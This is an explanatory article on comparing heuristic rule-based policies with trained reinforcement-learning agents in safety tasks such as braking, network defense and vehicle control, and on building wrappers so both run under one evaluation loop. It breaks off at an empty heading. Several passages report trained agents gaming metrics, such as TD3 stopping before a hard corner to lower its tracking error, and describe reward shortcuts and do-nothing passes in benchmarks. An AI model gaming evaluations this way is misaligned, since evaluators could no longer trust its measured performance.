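# Heuristic policies as baselines for learned safety agents: how to run rule-based systems and trained policies under one protocol

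## What a heuristic baseline is and why safety evaluations use one

A heuristic baseline is a rule-based system that researchers run on the same task as a trained agent so that they can compare the two scores. Such baselines are common in safety work, where rules often already handle the task. For example, a car brakes when the gap ahead gets too short, or security software disconnects a machine from the network when an alert fires. Both the baseline and the trained agent are policies, or procedures that turn what an agent observes into its next action. People write a heuristic policy as explicit rules or control laws and may tune its few parameters, but its structure does not come from training. A learned policy gets its behavior from training and is usually a neural network.

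### A car that must brake in time

As a simulated car approaches a stopped truck, its sensors deliver an observation many times a second, consisting of the car's speed *v* and its gap *d* to the truck. The policy returns an action, the brake pressure. An episode is one run, from when the simulator resets the car to its starting point until the car stops or hits the truck. Reward is the score for doing the task, say one point per meter traveled toward the destination. Cost is a separate count of harms or broken limits, say one per collision.

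A heuristic policy for this job can be a single rule. A car moving at speed *v* travels *vτ* meters during the delay *τ* before the brakes take effect, then needs *v*²/(2*a*) meters to stop if it slows at a constant rate *a*. The policy therefore brakes fully once the distance *d* to the truck satisfies *d* ≤ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*, where *m* is a safety margin. At 20 meters per second, with *a* = 6 m/s², a half-second delay and a five-meter margin, the policy applies the brakes about 48 meters from the truck.

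A learned policy starts without that line. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions over many episodes while an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, the discounted sum of the rewards *r*ₜ at each step *t*. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent often sees only part of the situation, a complication that McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security. For example, the braking car has no reading of the ice under the next thirty meters of road, and a network defender doesn't know which passwords an intruder has already stolen.

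### Two senses of "safety agent"

Safety agents include systems built to prevent harm, such as emergency braking, and systems that must stay within safety limits while doing another task, such as a delivery car's driving policy. Evaluators need to keep somewhat different records for each kind.

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) built a harm-preventing agent that defends a test network of eight machines. Every five seconds, it receives alert counts and the status of each machine, and it can isolate a machine, reboot it, increase its logging, plant a decoy or do nothing. An episode lasts 100 such steps. The reward is a single number that subtracts points for the intruder's progress and for disruption to legitimate users.

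Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates reward from cost for agents that must respect limits. Each step has a cost *c*ₜ, and the evaluator reports the expected total of γᵗ*c*ₜ and the share of steps with a violation. A policy with a high reward can still be unacceptable on those measures. The meaning of a baseline that does nothing also depends on the task. An emergency brake that never acts lets every avoidable crash happen, while a delivery car that never leaves the depot has a perfect safety record but delivers nothing.

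### The kinds of baseline

Evaluators mostly choose from the same set of baselines. The last one in the table uses privileged information, meaning simulator state that a policy could not observe once deployed.

| Baseline | In the braking task | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Never touches the brake | How much harm occurs without intervention |
| Acting at random | Draws a brake pressure by chance at each step | How much of the score the available actions yield without any judgment |
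| Simple rule | Brakes below a fixed gap, whatever the speed | Whether one obvious signal is enough |
| Expert-built heuristic | Uses the stopping-distance rule, with exceptions for wet roads | Whether learning adds anything to existing know-how |
| Classical controller | Recomputes the best brake pressure from an equation of motion at each step | Whether established control engineering already solves the task |
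| Reference policy | Brakes with the simulator's exact road friction | How much room for improvement remains |

Du and Kiekintveld compared three of these with three trained defenders. Their expert-built heuristic follows standard practice for deceiving intruders. It sets up a honeypot (a fake service that attracts attackers) on a public server and a decoy file on an internal one, isolates any machine that trips a decoy or raises a serious alert, and reboots an isolated machine once if it stays quiet. Of the two attackers, one was cautious and withdrew at any sign of a trap, while the other was opportunistic and pressed on. The scores below are means and standard deviations over five random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random draws), and scores closer to zero are better.

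| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −178 ± 24 | −285 ± 32 |
| Random | −152 ± 28 | −242 ± 38 |
| Expert-built heuristic | −138 ± 18 | −88 ± 15 |
| IQN (trained) | −118 ± 26 | −84 ± 21 |
| Rainbow (trained) | −102 ± 20 | −76 ± 17 |
| FOE-Dreamer (trained) | −48 ± 7 | −38 ± 5 |

The methods rank in the order a designer would hope for, but the gaps between them are uneven. Against the cautious attacker, the expert's rule is a weak baseline, only 14 points better than random action, which is less than one standard deviation. Against the opportunistic attacker, the rule is a strong baseline, and IQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method, beats it by only four points, well within the noise. FOE-Dreamer clearly beats the rule against both attackers.

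Simple rules can also be paired to represent competing strategies. *Baselines*, a documentation page for a wildfire-fighting benchmark, describes one rule that sends agents to the most intense fires and another that sends them to the weakest, which they can put out for quick reward. A trained agent that only matches the second rule may have learned to collect easy rewards while the dangerous fires spread.

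A reference policy is not necessarily optimal just because it has extra information. In CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used simulation of network defense, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, wrote a rule that reads directly from the simulator which machines the intruder holds, and restores them. They call it "a reference and no bound", since a policy with the same information could combine restoring with other actions and score higher. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found a clearer case in ALFWorld, a set of text games about household chores. The expert included with the benchmark has access to hidden state and solves 90.3% of the 134 unseen games, while a script without that access solved all of them.

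### What rules contribute to an evaluation

The most basic use of a rule is to test whether a task needs learning at all. McFadden and colleagues found that 8 of the 66 papers they examined gave neither an argument nor an experiment to justify learning over traditional methods, and 21 more gave only one of the two. In one of their own tests, which involved editing malware to evade a detector, a policy that chose its edits at random already did well. Much of the trained agents' apparent skill came from the actions their designers had given them. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) gave small networks random weights and, without training them, got good performance on several classic control tasks. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) had already recommended establishing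 simple baselines before moving to harder benchmarks and methods. In driving, an old rule has outperformed trained planners.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compared inaction, a hand-written rule, two trained agents and five people with experience in log analysis as responses to a two-hour automated attack on a network of 37 virtual machines. The rule blocks or shuts down whatever an alert implicates. Against an attacker that took the shortest path to the payroll machine, with simulated users at work on the network, inaction scored −2,883, the better of the two trained agents −5,812 and the rule −9,525. The three people who faced that attacker averaged −2,956, also no better than inaction. The attacker reached few valuable machines, and taking machines offline carried a large penalty.

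Against a more exploratory attacker, doing nothing worked less well than the better of the two trained agents. Whether a trained agent beat the rule depended on the alerts used in training. The agent trained on deliberately noisy alerts beat the rule under all four combinations of attacker and user activity, while the agent trained on clean alerts lost to it under all four.

Rules also represent current practice. Rice and colleagues note that automated playbooks already isolate or reinstall machines in live networks without a person in the loop, and they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. *COHORT* (2026) describes existing defensive agents as either running reactive playbooks or operating in abstract simulators. An organization that has a playbook needs to know whether the trained agent improves on it, which a comparison between two trained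 agents doesn't show.

A rule-based policy is also easier to inspect. When the braking rule fails, an engineer can put the speed and the gap into the inequality and see why. Nyberg and colleagues could analyze what their trained agents did but could not directly interpret the agents' policies. They trained a decision tree, a readable chain of yes-or-no tests, to imitate one of the policies, but the tree did not fully represent it.

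The least obvious use of a heuristic baseline is to check the benchmark itself. If the designers know which of two scripted policies should win and the other one wins, something is broken. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) made this check a formal requirement in *SciResearch-Eval*, their test of AI agents as experimenters. Before running any model, they checked that an oracle with access to the truth, a careful heuristic, several shortcut-taking policies and a naive policy ranked in the intended order on every family of tasks.

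Chen and Chen's script for ALFWorld visits cupboards and shelves in a fixed order, based on where objects usually lay in the training games, and at each stop checks only whether the target is there. Even that check doesn't require looking, because the game gives agents a list of permitted actions, and "take bowl" appears on it only when a bowl is present. A second script that read only the list also solved every unseen game. A high success rate on ALFWorld therefore cannot show that an agent perceives its surroundings, although many people had interpreted it that way.

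A do-nothing baseline exposes a different fault in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for language-model agents. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The scorer mostly checks the final state of the database, so an agent can pass these tasks by doing nothing. An agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks. Without the do-nothing baseline, a reader could mistake a 38% score on the airline tasks for partial competence.

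The scripted opponent needs the same scrutiny. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator in which an attack succeeds only after the attacker has scanned the target. A scripted attacker that skips the scan never compromises anything, so almost any defender looks excellent against it. Jankowski added an attacker that scans first.

### Weak controls and unfair ones

Bista calls a baseline "an experimental control", and Rice and colleagues describe their hand-written defenders as "controls, not proposals". A heuristic baseline is meant to hold the task fixed while the method changes, so the rule doesn't have to be the best way to do the job. A badly chosen control distorts the result, making the trained policy look either better or worse than it is.

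A weak baseline makes the learned agent look better than it is. Against the opportunistic attacker, FOE-Dreamer cut the loss by 87% relative to doing nothing, but by 57% relative to the expert's rule. Only the second figure helps decide whether to replace a playbook. In CAGE Challenge 4, doing nothing scores −6,592.68, while the two best-known trained defenders score about −191 and −131, so beating inaction is almost no evidence of how good either defender is. Bista gives a subtler example. A new method designed to respect limits will naturally commit fewer violations than a standard one trained without any, so a serious comparison would include a rule-based safety controller. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that poor tuning can also weaken a baseline, since designers know how to tune their own method better than its rivals.

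An unfair baseline hides the merit of the learned policy. For example, a braking rule might receive the exact friction of the road while the learned policy receives only speed and gap. If the learned policy then crashes more often on ice, the result measures the value of a friction sensor. McFadden and colleagues therefore recommend giving the compared approaches equivalent information and capabilities. A policy with privileged information still belongs in the results, labeled as a reference.

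### Are rules too narrow to be worth comparing?

Critics of rule-based systems argue that each rule covers only the situations its author foresaw, and that people must keep rewriting it as conditions change. If they are right, a trained agent might score lower than a rule on a current benchmark and still be the better long-term choice.

The charge of narrowness can be tested by changing something after the design is finished and seeing which policy's performance drops more. Trained policies can do much worse after such a change. McFadden and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that heads straight for a network's critical server. It scored −19.0 against that attacker, where zero is perfect, but −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. Just reversing the order in which attacker and defender moved lowered another defender's score from −17.2 to −72.7.

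Nyberg and colleagues varied the conditions for both kinds of policy. Removing a few machines at random before an episode had no significant effect on any defender, including the rule. Adding simulated users, whose ordinary work sets off false alerts, increased the rule's losses against the direct attacker by 101% and the two trained agents' losses by 80% and 109%. These results suggest that the rule was about as brittle as the trained agents, but they come from one network and roughly thirty episodes per agent. The rule also applied to any machine with an alert, and a playbook that named particular machines would probably have done worse.

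Upkeep is harder to judge from benchmark scores. Settling the question would require comparing the hours people spend revising a playbook over a year of changes to a real network with the resources needed to retrain and recheck a learned policy over the same year. Du and Kiekintveld needed three days on a graphics processor to train each configuration, with eight copies of the test network running in parallel. A learned policy may also still depend on rules. Every defender in the cyber range, trained or not, used the same detection layer, which included 586 rules from a public repository and a hand-made mapping from alerts to attack steps. Someone has to maintain that layer whichever policy is used.

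## Wrapping a rule-based system so that it runs like a trained policy

To compare a rule with a trained policy, an evaluator needs one piece of code that can run either of them. That code needs little from a policy, which only has to clear its memory when an episode starts and turn each observation into an action:

```
for seed in evaluation_seeds:
    observation = environment.reset(seed)
    policy.reset()
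    while the episode is running:
        asserted = policy.act(observation)
        observation, outcome = environment.step(asserted)
        record(seed, asserted, outcome)
```

The outcome includes the reward, the cost, the action the environment executed and, on the last step, the reason the episode ended. A braking rule, a neural network or a random baseline can serve as the policy in this loop.

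Many simulators already follow this pattern. In Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement-learning environments, the `step` function takes an action and returns an observation, a reward, two flags for the end of an episode and a dictionary of extra information. It has no separate return values for cost and executed action, so these usually go into the dictionary. Grid2Op, a simulator of power-grid operation, also standardizes the policy interface. Its agents share a base class, and a new agent only has to implement one method, `act`.

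Fitting a rule into the loop is harder than it looks, because a rule for a real car works in meters and seconds, while a simulator built for training may deliver an array of numbers between −1 and 1. The wrapper translates between the two without changing the policy's decisions. Gym-Khana's *MPC Controllers*, for example, describes how a bridge in the driving simulator converts observations into the state a classical controller expects, then converts the controller's output back into an action.

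### Decoding the observation

Suppose a rule-based system brakes when the car would hit the one ahead in less than 2 seconds if neither changed speed. The system calculates this time by dividing the gap between the cars by their closing speed. With a gap of 30 meters and a closing speed of 12 m/s, the time is 2.5 seconds, so the system does not brake.

Now suppose the simulator divides distances by 100 m and speeds by 50 m/s, since neural networks train better on inputs of similar size. The observation then contains 0.30 and 0.24. If the wrapper passes these numbers to the rule unchanged, the rule computes 0.30/0.24 = 1.25, which is below 2, and the car brakes when it shouldn't. With a distance range *D* and a speed range *V*, the rule computes (*d*/*D*)/(*v*/*V*) = (*d*/*v*)(*V*/*D*). Here *V*/*D* is 0.5, so the car brakes at 4 seconds instead of 2.

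Nothing crashes, and the results may even look plausible. The rule would probably have few collisions and a low reward, and a reader might conclude that hand-written rules are overcautious. The correct version multiplies the ranges back in first:

```
def act(observation):
    gap = observation.gap * 100           # meters
    closing = observation.closing * 50    # meters per second
    if closing > 0 and gap / closing < 2.0:
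        return FULL_BRAKE
    return NO_BRAKE
```

The first two lines of the function belong to the wrapper, and the rest are the rule. The rule checks that the closing speed is positive because a car that is pulling away gives a negative quotient, which is also below 2.

This mistake is easy to make with highway-env, a widely used driving simulator that normalizes and clips its list of nearby vehicles by default. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Observations* gives an example with ranges of 100 m and 20 m/s, which turn an unconverted 2-second rule into a 10-second rule. At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the rule would brake for every car the observation can represent.

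Multiplication can't undo the error that clipping causes. If a car is 50 meters away and closing at 30 m/s, the collision is 1.7 seconds away and the rule should brake. But if the observation is clipped to 20 m/s, the decoded time is 2.5 seconds and the rule doesn't brake. The evaluator has to widen the clipping range, which also changes the learned policy's input and may require retraining it.

The wrapper also has to handle other conventions on the same page. In relative coordinates, a car that the agent is catching up with has a negative speed, so the wrapper has to flip the sign to get the closing speed. When fewer cars are nearby than the array has rows, the simulator fills the spare rows with zeros. A wrapper that ignores the "presence" column reads each spare row as a car at zero distance with zero closing speed. Unlike the vehicle list, the simulator's lidar observation divides distances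 and speeds by the same number, which cancels in the quotient. A wrapper that doesn't undo the scaling would therefore work with lidar and fail after a switch to the vehicle list.

### Memory and actions

Many rules depend on more than the current observation. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes its command from an error *e* as *u* = *k*ₚ*e* + *k*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *k*_d d*e*/d*t*, so it stores the running integral and the previous error. If the wrapper doesn't clear them at reset, errors from the first episode affect the commands in the second. Du and Kiekintveld's network-defense heuristic reboots an isolated machine once, so it keeps a list of the machines it has rebooted. If the wrapper didn't clear that list, the heuristic would never reboot those machines again, and its average score would change without any error message.

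Parallel evaluation makes memory harder to manage. *RoboScope Kit* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for testing robot policies in which several simulators share one loaded policy, so requests from different episodes arrive interleaved. Every request carries an episode identifier, and a policy with memory stores its history under that identifier. The policy keeps its weights from `load` to `unload`, but keeps each episode's memory only from `reset` to `end_episode`. A rule that stores its integral in a single ordinary variable will mix up episodes when simulators share it, even if it works correctly with one simulator.

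Next, the wrapper translates the rule's decision into the simulator's action format. Formats differ widely, even between two robot benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' toolkit. LIBERO takes seven numbers that describe a change in the gripper's pose and whether to open or close the gripper. RoboTwin takes fourteen absolute targets for the joints and grippers of two arms. A controller that sent RoboTwin small changes instead of absolute targets would command both arms toward joint positions near zero.

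The wrapper may also need to convert the rule's outputs to the simulator's scale. If a rule's brake runs from 0 to 1 while the simulator's runs from −1 to 1, an unconverted 0 applies the brake halfway instead of releasing it. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* lists two relevant wrappers: `RescaleAction` maps one range linearly onto another, and `ClipAction` cuts off values outside the allowed range. They are not interchangeable when several actuators work together, because clipping can change the ratio between commands. If a controller asks two thrusters for 2 and 1 and the limit is 1, clipping gives 1 and 1, which pushes the vehicle in a different direction. Dividing both commands by 2 gives 1 and 0.5, which keeps the direction and halves the force.

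Some environments also supply a mask, which marks the currently legal actions. With a neural network, the wrapper usually sets the probability of every illegal action to zero before the policy chooses. A rule may have no probabilities, so it needs an ordered list of preferences, such as "isolate the machine, otherwise reboot it, otherwise wait". The wrapper then takes the first legal entry. The rule's author should write that list, because a wrapper that picks its own substitute is making decisions that the rule should make. A mask can also reveal hidden state, as the list of permitted actions does in ALFWorld.

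Without a mask, the environment may discard an illegal request. In Grid2Op, the environment replaces an action that it cannot interpret unambiguously with "do nothing", according to the tutorial notebook *03 Action.ipynb*. An evaluator who doesn't know this could blame the rule for inaction.

### Seeds, clocks, errors and logs

A fixed rule draws no random numbers, but a learned policy may sample its actions, and a random baseline always does. If the policy and the environment share a random number generator, each draw by the policy shifts all later draws by the environment, so two policies that start from the same seed face different traffic. Gymnasium keeps a separate generator inside the environment, which `reset` seeds. The Farama Foundation documents another seed for sampling from the action space, and a random baseline needs both seeds.

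Gymnasium also distinguishes between episodes that are "terminated" because the task ends, as in a crash, and those that are "truncated" because time runs out. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the agent has no access to the time limit because the observation does not contain it. If a car stops safely behind a truck and waits until the limit, the episode is truncated, and an evaluator who counts every episode without an arrival as a failure penalizes the car for braking correctly. A rule that counts its own steps could also predict when the episode will end. Gymnasium has a wrapper that adds the step number to the observation, so an evaluator can give it to both policies or to neither.

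A rule's behavior depends on how often the loop calls the policy. The Farama Foundation lists highway-env's defaults as 15 simulation steps per second and one policy decision per second. Suppose a rule brakes when the time to collision is 2 seconds or less. With a gap of 30 meters closing at 12 m/s, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, so the rule doesn't brake. At the next decision, one second later, the gap is 18 meters and only 1.5 seconds remain. Depending on when the decisions fall, the rule can start braking with anywhere from 1 to 2 seconds left.

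Some learned robot policies decide even less often relative to the simulator. The RoboTwin policy that Wu and colleagues tested returns sixteen actions at a time and uses only one of every sixteen camera images, so the toolkit can save time by not rendering the others. On the skipped steps, the toolkit passes along the previous observation. This is harmless for that policy, but a rule that reacts at every step would act on old images if its wrapper used the same setting.

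Evaluators need to decide how to handle errors before the first run. When a simulator process crashes in Wu and colleagues' toolkit, the toolkit discards the partial records and replays that batch from its first episode, so every episode still counts once. When the process that holds the policy crashes, the whole evaluation stops. For a rule that will run unattended, a crash inside the rule should probably count as a failed episode. Catching the error and returning "do nothing" would hide the bug and make the rule behave like the do-nothing baseline whenever it crashes.

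Before any episode, the toolkit also checks that the benchmark supplies every input the policy requires. During the run, it checks the type and shape of observations and actions. These checks would miss the braking error, because 0.30 and 30 are both valid numbers.

Finally, the log should record both the requested action and the executed one. In Grid2Op, a generator may take several steps to reach the output an operator requests because its ramp rate is limited. The notebook *06 Redispatching Curtailment.ipynb* shows that the observation reports both the target and what the simulator has implemented. In the braking task, logging both would show whether the rule issued the brake command too late or the simulated brakes responded slowly.

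### Testing the wrapper

The easiest way to test the wrapper is with a set of cases whose correct actions a person can work out by hand. The evaluator puts the simulator into each state, lets it produce its normal observation and checks the final action, which tests the decoding, the rule and the action translation together.

| Gap | Closing speed | Correct action | Likely cause of a wrong answer |
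|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 12 m/s | Don't brake (2.5 s) | The rule received normalized values |
| 20 m | 12 m/s | Brake (1.7 s) | Wrong sign for speed, or a reversed brake scale |
| 50 m | 30 m/s | Brake (1.7 s) | The observation clipped the speed |
| 30 m | −5 m/s | Don't brake | No check that the gap is shrinking |
| 30 m | 0 m/s | Don't brake | Division by zero |
| No car | – | Don't brake | A zero-filled row counted as a car |

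A rule-based system can also be run on recorded cases. *Choosing What to Observe* (2026) ran two scripted reference controllers on 30 archived test worlds in which a language model had already chosen which hidden parts to reveal. The replay first confirmed that the recorded observations matched the worlds, and it revealed a hidden value only after the controller had selected it. This worked because the hidden values were fixed in advance. In a driving log, the recorded traffic can't react if the rule brakes where the original driver didn't. The log can therefore be used to check the rule's decision at each recorded moment, but not how the rest of the episode would have gone.

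When the rule already runs outside the wrapper, the strongest test of the wrapper is to compare the wrapped and native versions episode by episode. Wu and colleagues did this for a trained robot policy on 5,000 RoboTwin episodes. Their toolkit and the original evaluation code both recorded 2,313 successes, and each episode had the same outcome and ended on the same step in both.

Equal totals alone would have been weaker evidence, because they can hide differences in individual episodes. On a set of 500 episodes with the same policy, Wu and colleagues' toolkit recorded 232 successes and another evaluation system, RLinf, recorded 230, but only 434 of the outcomes matched. RLinf alone recorded a success in 32 episodes, and the toolkit alone did in 34.

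The computing setup can cause some disagreement. On LIBERO, changing the number of parallel simulators in Wu and colleagues' toolkit altered between 1 and 28 of 500 outcomes, though the total number of successes changed by at most ten. An evaluator should therefore start with one simulator and one copy of the policy, the configuration in which the toolkit reproduced all 500 outcomes of the original LIBERO code. A deterministic rule should also reproduce its original outcomes in this configuration, so any mismatch suggests a fault in the wrapper.

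To check that memory doesn't carry over between episodes, the evaluator can run episode A, then episode B, then A again with the same seed. The two runs of A must match action for action. Running A and B at the same time, with their requests interleaved, catches a rule that stores both episodes' memory in one place.

The logger should be tested too, because a logger that draws a random number or modifies an observation changes the experiment. *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a 2026 paper on extracting readable rules from trained agents, reports such a test for a program that monitored an agent during training. The agent's weights and a hash of its behavior (a short fingerprint of the full record) were identical with and without the program. The same comparison can be used to test a wrapper's logger.

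### Adding models, constraints and disturbances to the interface

The basic loop suits policies that need only observations, but many classical controllers also need equations that predict how the robot will move. Safety evaluations also need a common definition of a violation. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) found that existing test environments lacked a single interface for both control methods and reinforcement learning, particularly one that exposes prior knowledge of the system.

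Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built such an interface, *safe-control-gym*, on top of Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. At each reset, the environment returns the equations of motion, the cost function and the constraints in symbolic form, so a controller can differentiate them or plan with them. At each step, it returns the value of every constraint, written as a function *c*(*x*, *u*) of the state *x* and the action *u* that must stay at or below zero. For example, keeping at least five meters from the car ahead would be 5 − *d* ≤ 0, where *d* is the distance in meters. The environment therefore computes violations the same way for every policy, including one that ignores the constraints.

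The third extension makes disturbances repeatable, so an evaluator can test a controller and a neural network under the same ones, such as a gust of wind. In a configuration file, the evaluator can add noise, a lasting shift or a sudden impulse to the actions or measurements, apply an outside force to the robot, or randomize its mass and dimensions.

Yuan and colleagues used the suite to compare three families of methods on balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simulated drone along a path. The classical control method, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), computes its feedback from a linear approximation of the system's equations of motion. The learning-based control method, GP-MPC, starts with a deliberately inaccurate physical model, learns a correction from data and plans several steps ahead. The standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and SAC, receive no physical model.

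On the cart, GP-MPC closely matched an LQR that had the true parameters. On the drone, LQR made relatively large errors because its linear approximation was poor in fast maneuvers. Before any learning, GP-MPC already performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated data. It then converged with roughly a tenth of the data they needed, or less. With enough training, both reinforcement-learning methods performed comparably to GP-MPC on the cart, and PPO matched it on the drone.

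The safety results had a similar pattern. GP-MPC needed far fewer training examples to reduce its constraint violations than PPO with a "safety layer", a learned filter that corrects dangerous actions. After training, the two had similar levels of violations. Plain PPO also reduced its violations, but not to GP-MPC's level.

Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's efficiency largely to its reasonable starting model. Their comparison therefore measures how much data a physical model can replace, which is more useful to someone who has such a model. In Brunke and colleagues' demonstrations in the same suite, GP-MPC used 80 seconds of data to stabilize a drone, while each reinforcement-learning method used over nine hours of data to stabilize a cart-pole. This gap is even larger, but the tasks differ, and Brunke and colleagues say they did not intend the results to rank the approaches.

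### Ten controllers on one underwater vehicle

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) tested a larger group of controllers with one evaluator. Each episode simulates an underwater vehicle with eight thrusters that follows an L-shaped pipeline about ten meters long. The vehicle should stay 1.2 meters from the pipe, never come closer than 1 meter, and avoid rocks. An episode succeeds if the vehicle reaches the end of the route within 52 seconds without a collision, a flip or another violation.

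Chin and colleagues trained five policies with different reinforcement-learning algorithms and built six classical or model-based controllers. Their evaluation functions call only `act(observation)`. They first wrote these functions for PPO, so a compatibility layer gives every other controller the same interface as a PPO policy. Each controller ran 30 episodes with randomized rocks and starting positions. The SAC files were lost after a rerun, so the results include only four learned policies.

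| Controller | How it works | Success | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.142 m |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.146 m |
| DDPG | Reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 0.375 m |
| TD3 | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0.055 m |
| Neuro-fuzzy (ANFIS) | Small network trained to imitate the PID controller | 100% | 0.211 m |
| PID | Responds to the error, its sum over time and its rate of change | 100% | 0.215 m |
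| Feedback linearization | Uses the equations of motion to cancel the vehicle's own dynamics | 100% | 0.231 m |
| Fuzzy logic | Blends 25 hand-written if-then rules per control channel | 100% | 0.243 m |
| Sliding mode | Drives a mix of error and rate of change toward zero | 100% | 0.293 m |
| Model predictive control | Simulates many short plans and executes the first action of the best | 80% | 0.177 m |

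The two best learned policies tracked the pipe more closely than any hand-designed controller that completed every episode. But a PID controller with no training and no model of the vehicle completed every episode, while two of the four learned policies did not. If only one learning algorithm had been compared with PID, the result would have depended on which one, since PPO did better than PID and DDPG and TD3 did worse.

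TD3 has the smallest tracking error in the table and would rank first on that metric alone, but it never finished the route. It followed the first straight stretch almost perfectly, then stopped at the corner and stayed there until time ran out. By design, the evaluation code measures error only over the part of the route that the vehicle travelled, so stopping before the hard part lowered TD3's error.

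Chin and colleagues write that feedback linearization "matches or exceeds" the tracking accuracy of PPO and TRPO, but the error they report for it is about 60% larger. Feedback linearization also uses the simulator's exact equations, which no controller of a real vehicle would have. The neuro-fuzzy controller is also hard to count as a classical success, because it is a learned policy, trained to copy a hand-written PID controller.

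Each controller comes from a single training or tuning run on one route, and 30 episodes may not reveal rare failures. By the interval formula Chin and colleagues use, 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. They also note that they deliberately gave model predictive control a small planning budget, so its 80% may understate how well the method can perform.

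### Why the same function call can still be unfair

Chin and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the controllers share the guidance geometry and thruster map, "any performance difference reflects the control law itself". The learned policies receive four numbers about the nearest rock, none of which the PID law uses. The PID controller steers toward a point 1.5 meters ahead on the route, while the learned policies receive their alignment with the nearest stretch of pipe. The classical controllers compute a desired force, which shared code distributes over the thrusters, whereas the learned policies command all eight thrusters directly. Each of these choices may be reasonable, but `act(observation)` hides them all, along with any difference in tuning effort.

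The function call also hides differences in computing time, because in the basic loop the simulator pauses while the policy computes. Wu and colleagues measured 55 milliseconds for one decision by a robot policy on their hardware. A car closing at 12 m/s covers about 66 centimeters in that time, while a one-line braking rule decides almost instantly. Unless the wrapper delays each action by the policy's computing time, the comparison favors the slower policy by ignoring the distance the car would travel while it computes.

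A bug in shared code applies to every controller but can affect some more than others. Chin and colleagues found that an early version of their environment gave a vehicle credit for progress along the second leg of the pipeline even if it had cut the corner. In one episode, a vehicle got credit for 9.31 of the 10 meters without coming within 1.86 meters of the corner. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could have learned this shortcut because it earned reward, while a PID controller steers by its distance from the pipe, regardless of reward. Chin and colleagues fixed the flaw for all controllers.

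The simulation library Myriad has an `evaluate()` function that accepts both hand-coded and trained controllers. Myriad's tutorial *Classic Controllers on Pendulum* uses it on a task in which the controller must swing a hanging pole upright. Over 50 episodes, random actions averaged −617, a rule that applies full torque against the motion averaged −83, and a smoother version of that rule averaged −51. The tutorial presents these scores as targets for learning agents.

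However, both rules only slow the pole down, so they can't swing up a pole that starts out hanging. The smoother rule's best episode still lost only 0.3 points in 200 steps, even though the penalty is supposed to grow with the pole's distance from upright and random actions lost as many as 1,416 points. Either some episodes start with the pole already near the top, or the code measures the angle differently from the description. Watching a few episodes would show which is true. Until someone does, a trained agent that beats −51 may not have learned to swing the pole up.

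## When the interface changes the score: dropped and charged actions in cyber defense

In the braking task, an action takes one step, so the policy can act whenever the evaluation loop calls it. In CAGE Challenge 4, the network-defense simulation that Rice and colleagues audited, some actions take up to five steps, and the loop keeps calling the policy while they run. A trained defender that requests new actions during those calls can lose 100 to 150 points per episode, almost none of it from damage to the network. That loss is two to three times the gap between the two best-known trained defenders.

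### The task

The benchmark comes from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defense-research partnership of five countries. The documentation, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, describes a fictional military base whose network supports drone patrols. Five agents defend the network. Four guard one security zone each, and the fifth guards the three headquarters zones. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, and the numbers change from episode to episode.

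Simulated employees work on these machines. They sometimes set off false alerts and occasionally open a phishing email that lets the attacker in. The attacker starts on a contractor's network that nobody defends, so the defenders can never remove it completely. It follows a script that sets the probabilities of its next action on a machine based on its current level of access, which ranges from knowing only the machine's address to full control.

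An episode lasts 500 steps. The defenders start at zero and can only lose points, and all five share one score. For example, they lose 1 point when an employee at headquarters can't work, 3 when the attacker disrupts a service there, and 10 when it disrupts a service in an operational zone whose mission is under way. The defenders have these actions:

| Action | Steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malicious files on a machine |
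| DeployDecoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert when the attacker touches it |
| Remove | 3 | Stops the malicious processes on a machine |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a machine to a known good state, during which nobody can use it |
| BlockTraffic, AllowTraffic | 1 | Closes or opens the connection with another zone |
| Monitor | 1 | Collects alerts, and also runs automatically |
| Sleep | 1 | Does nothing |

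### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

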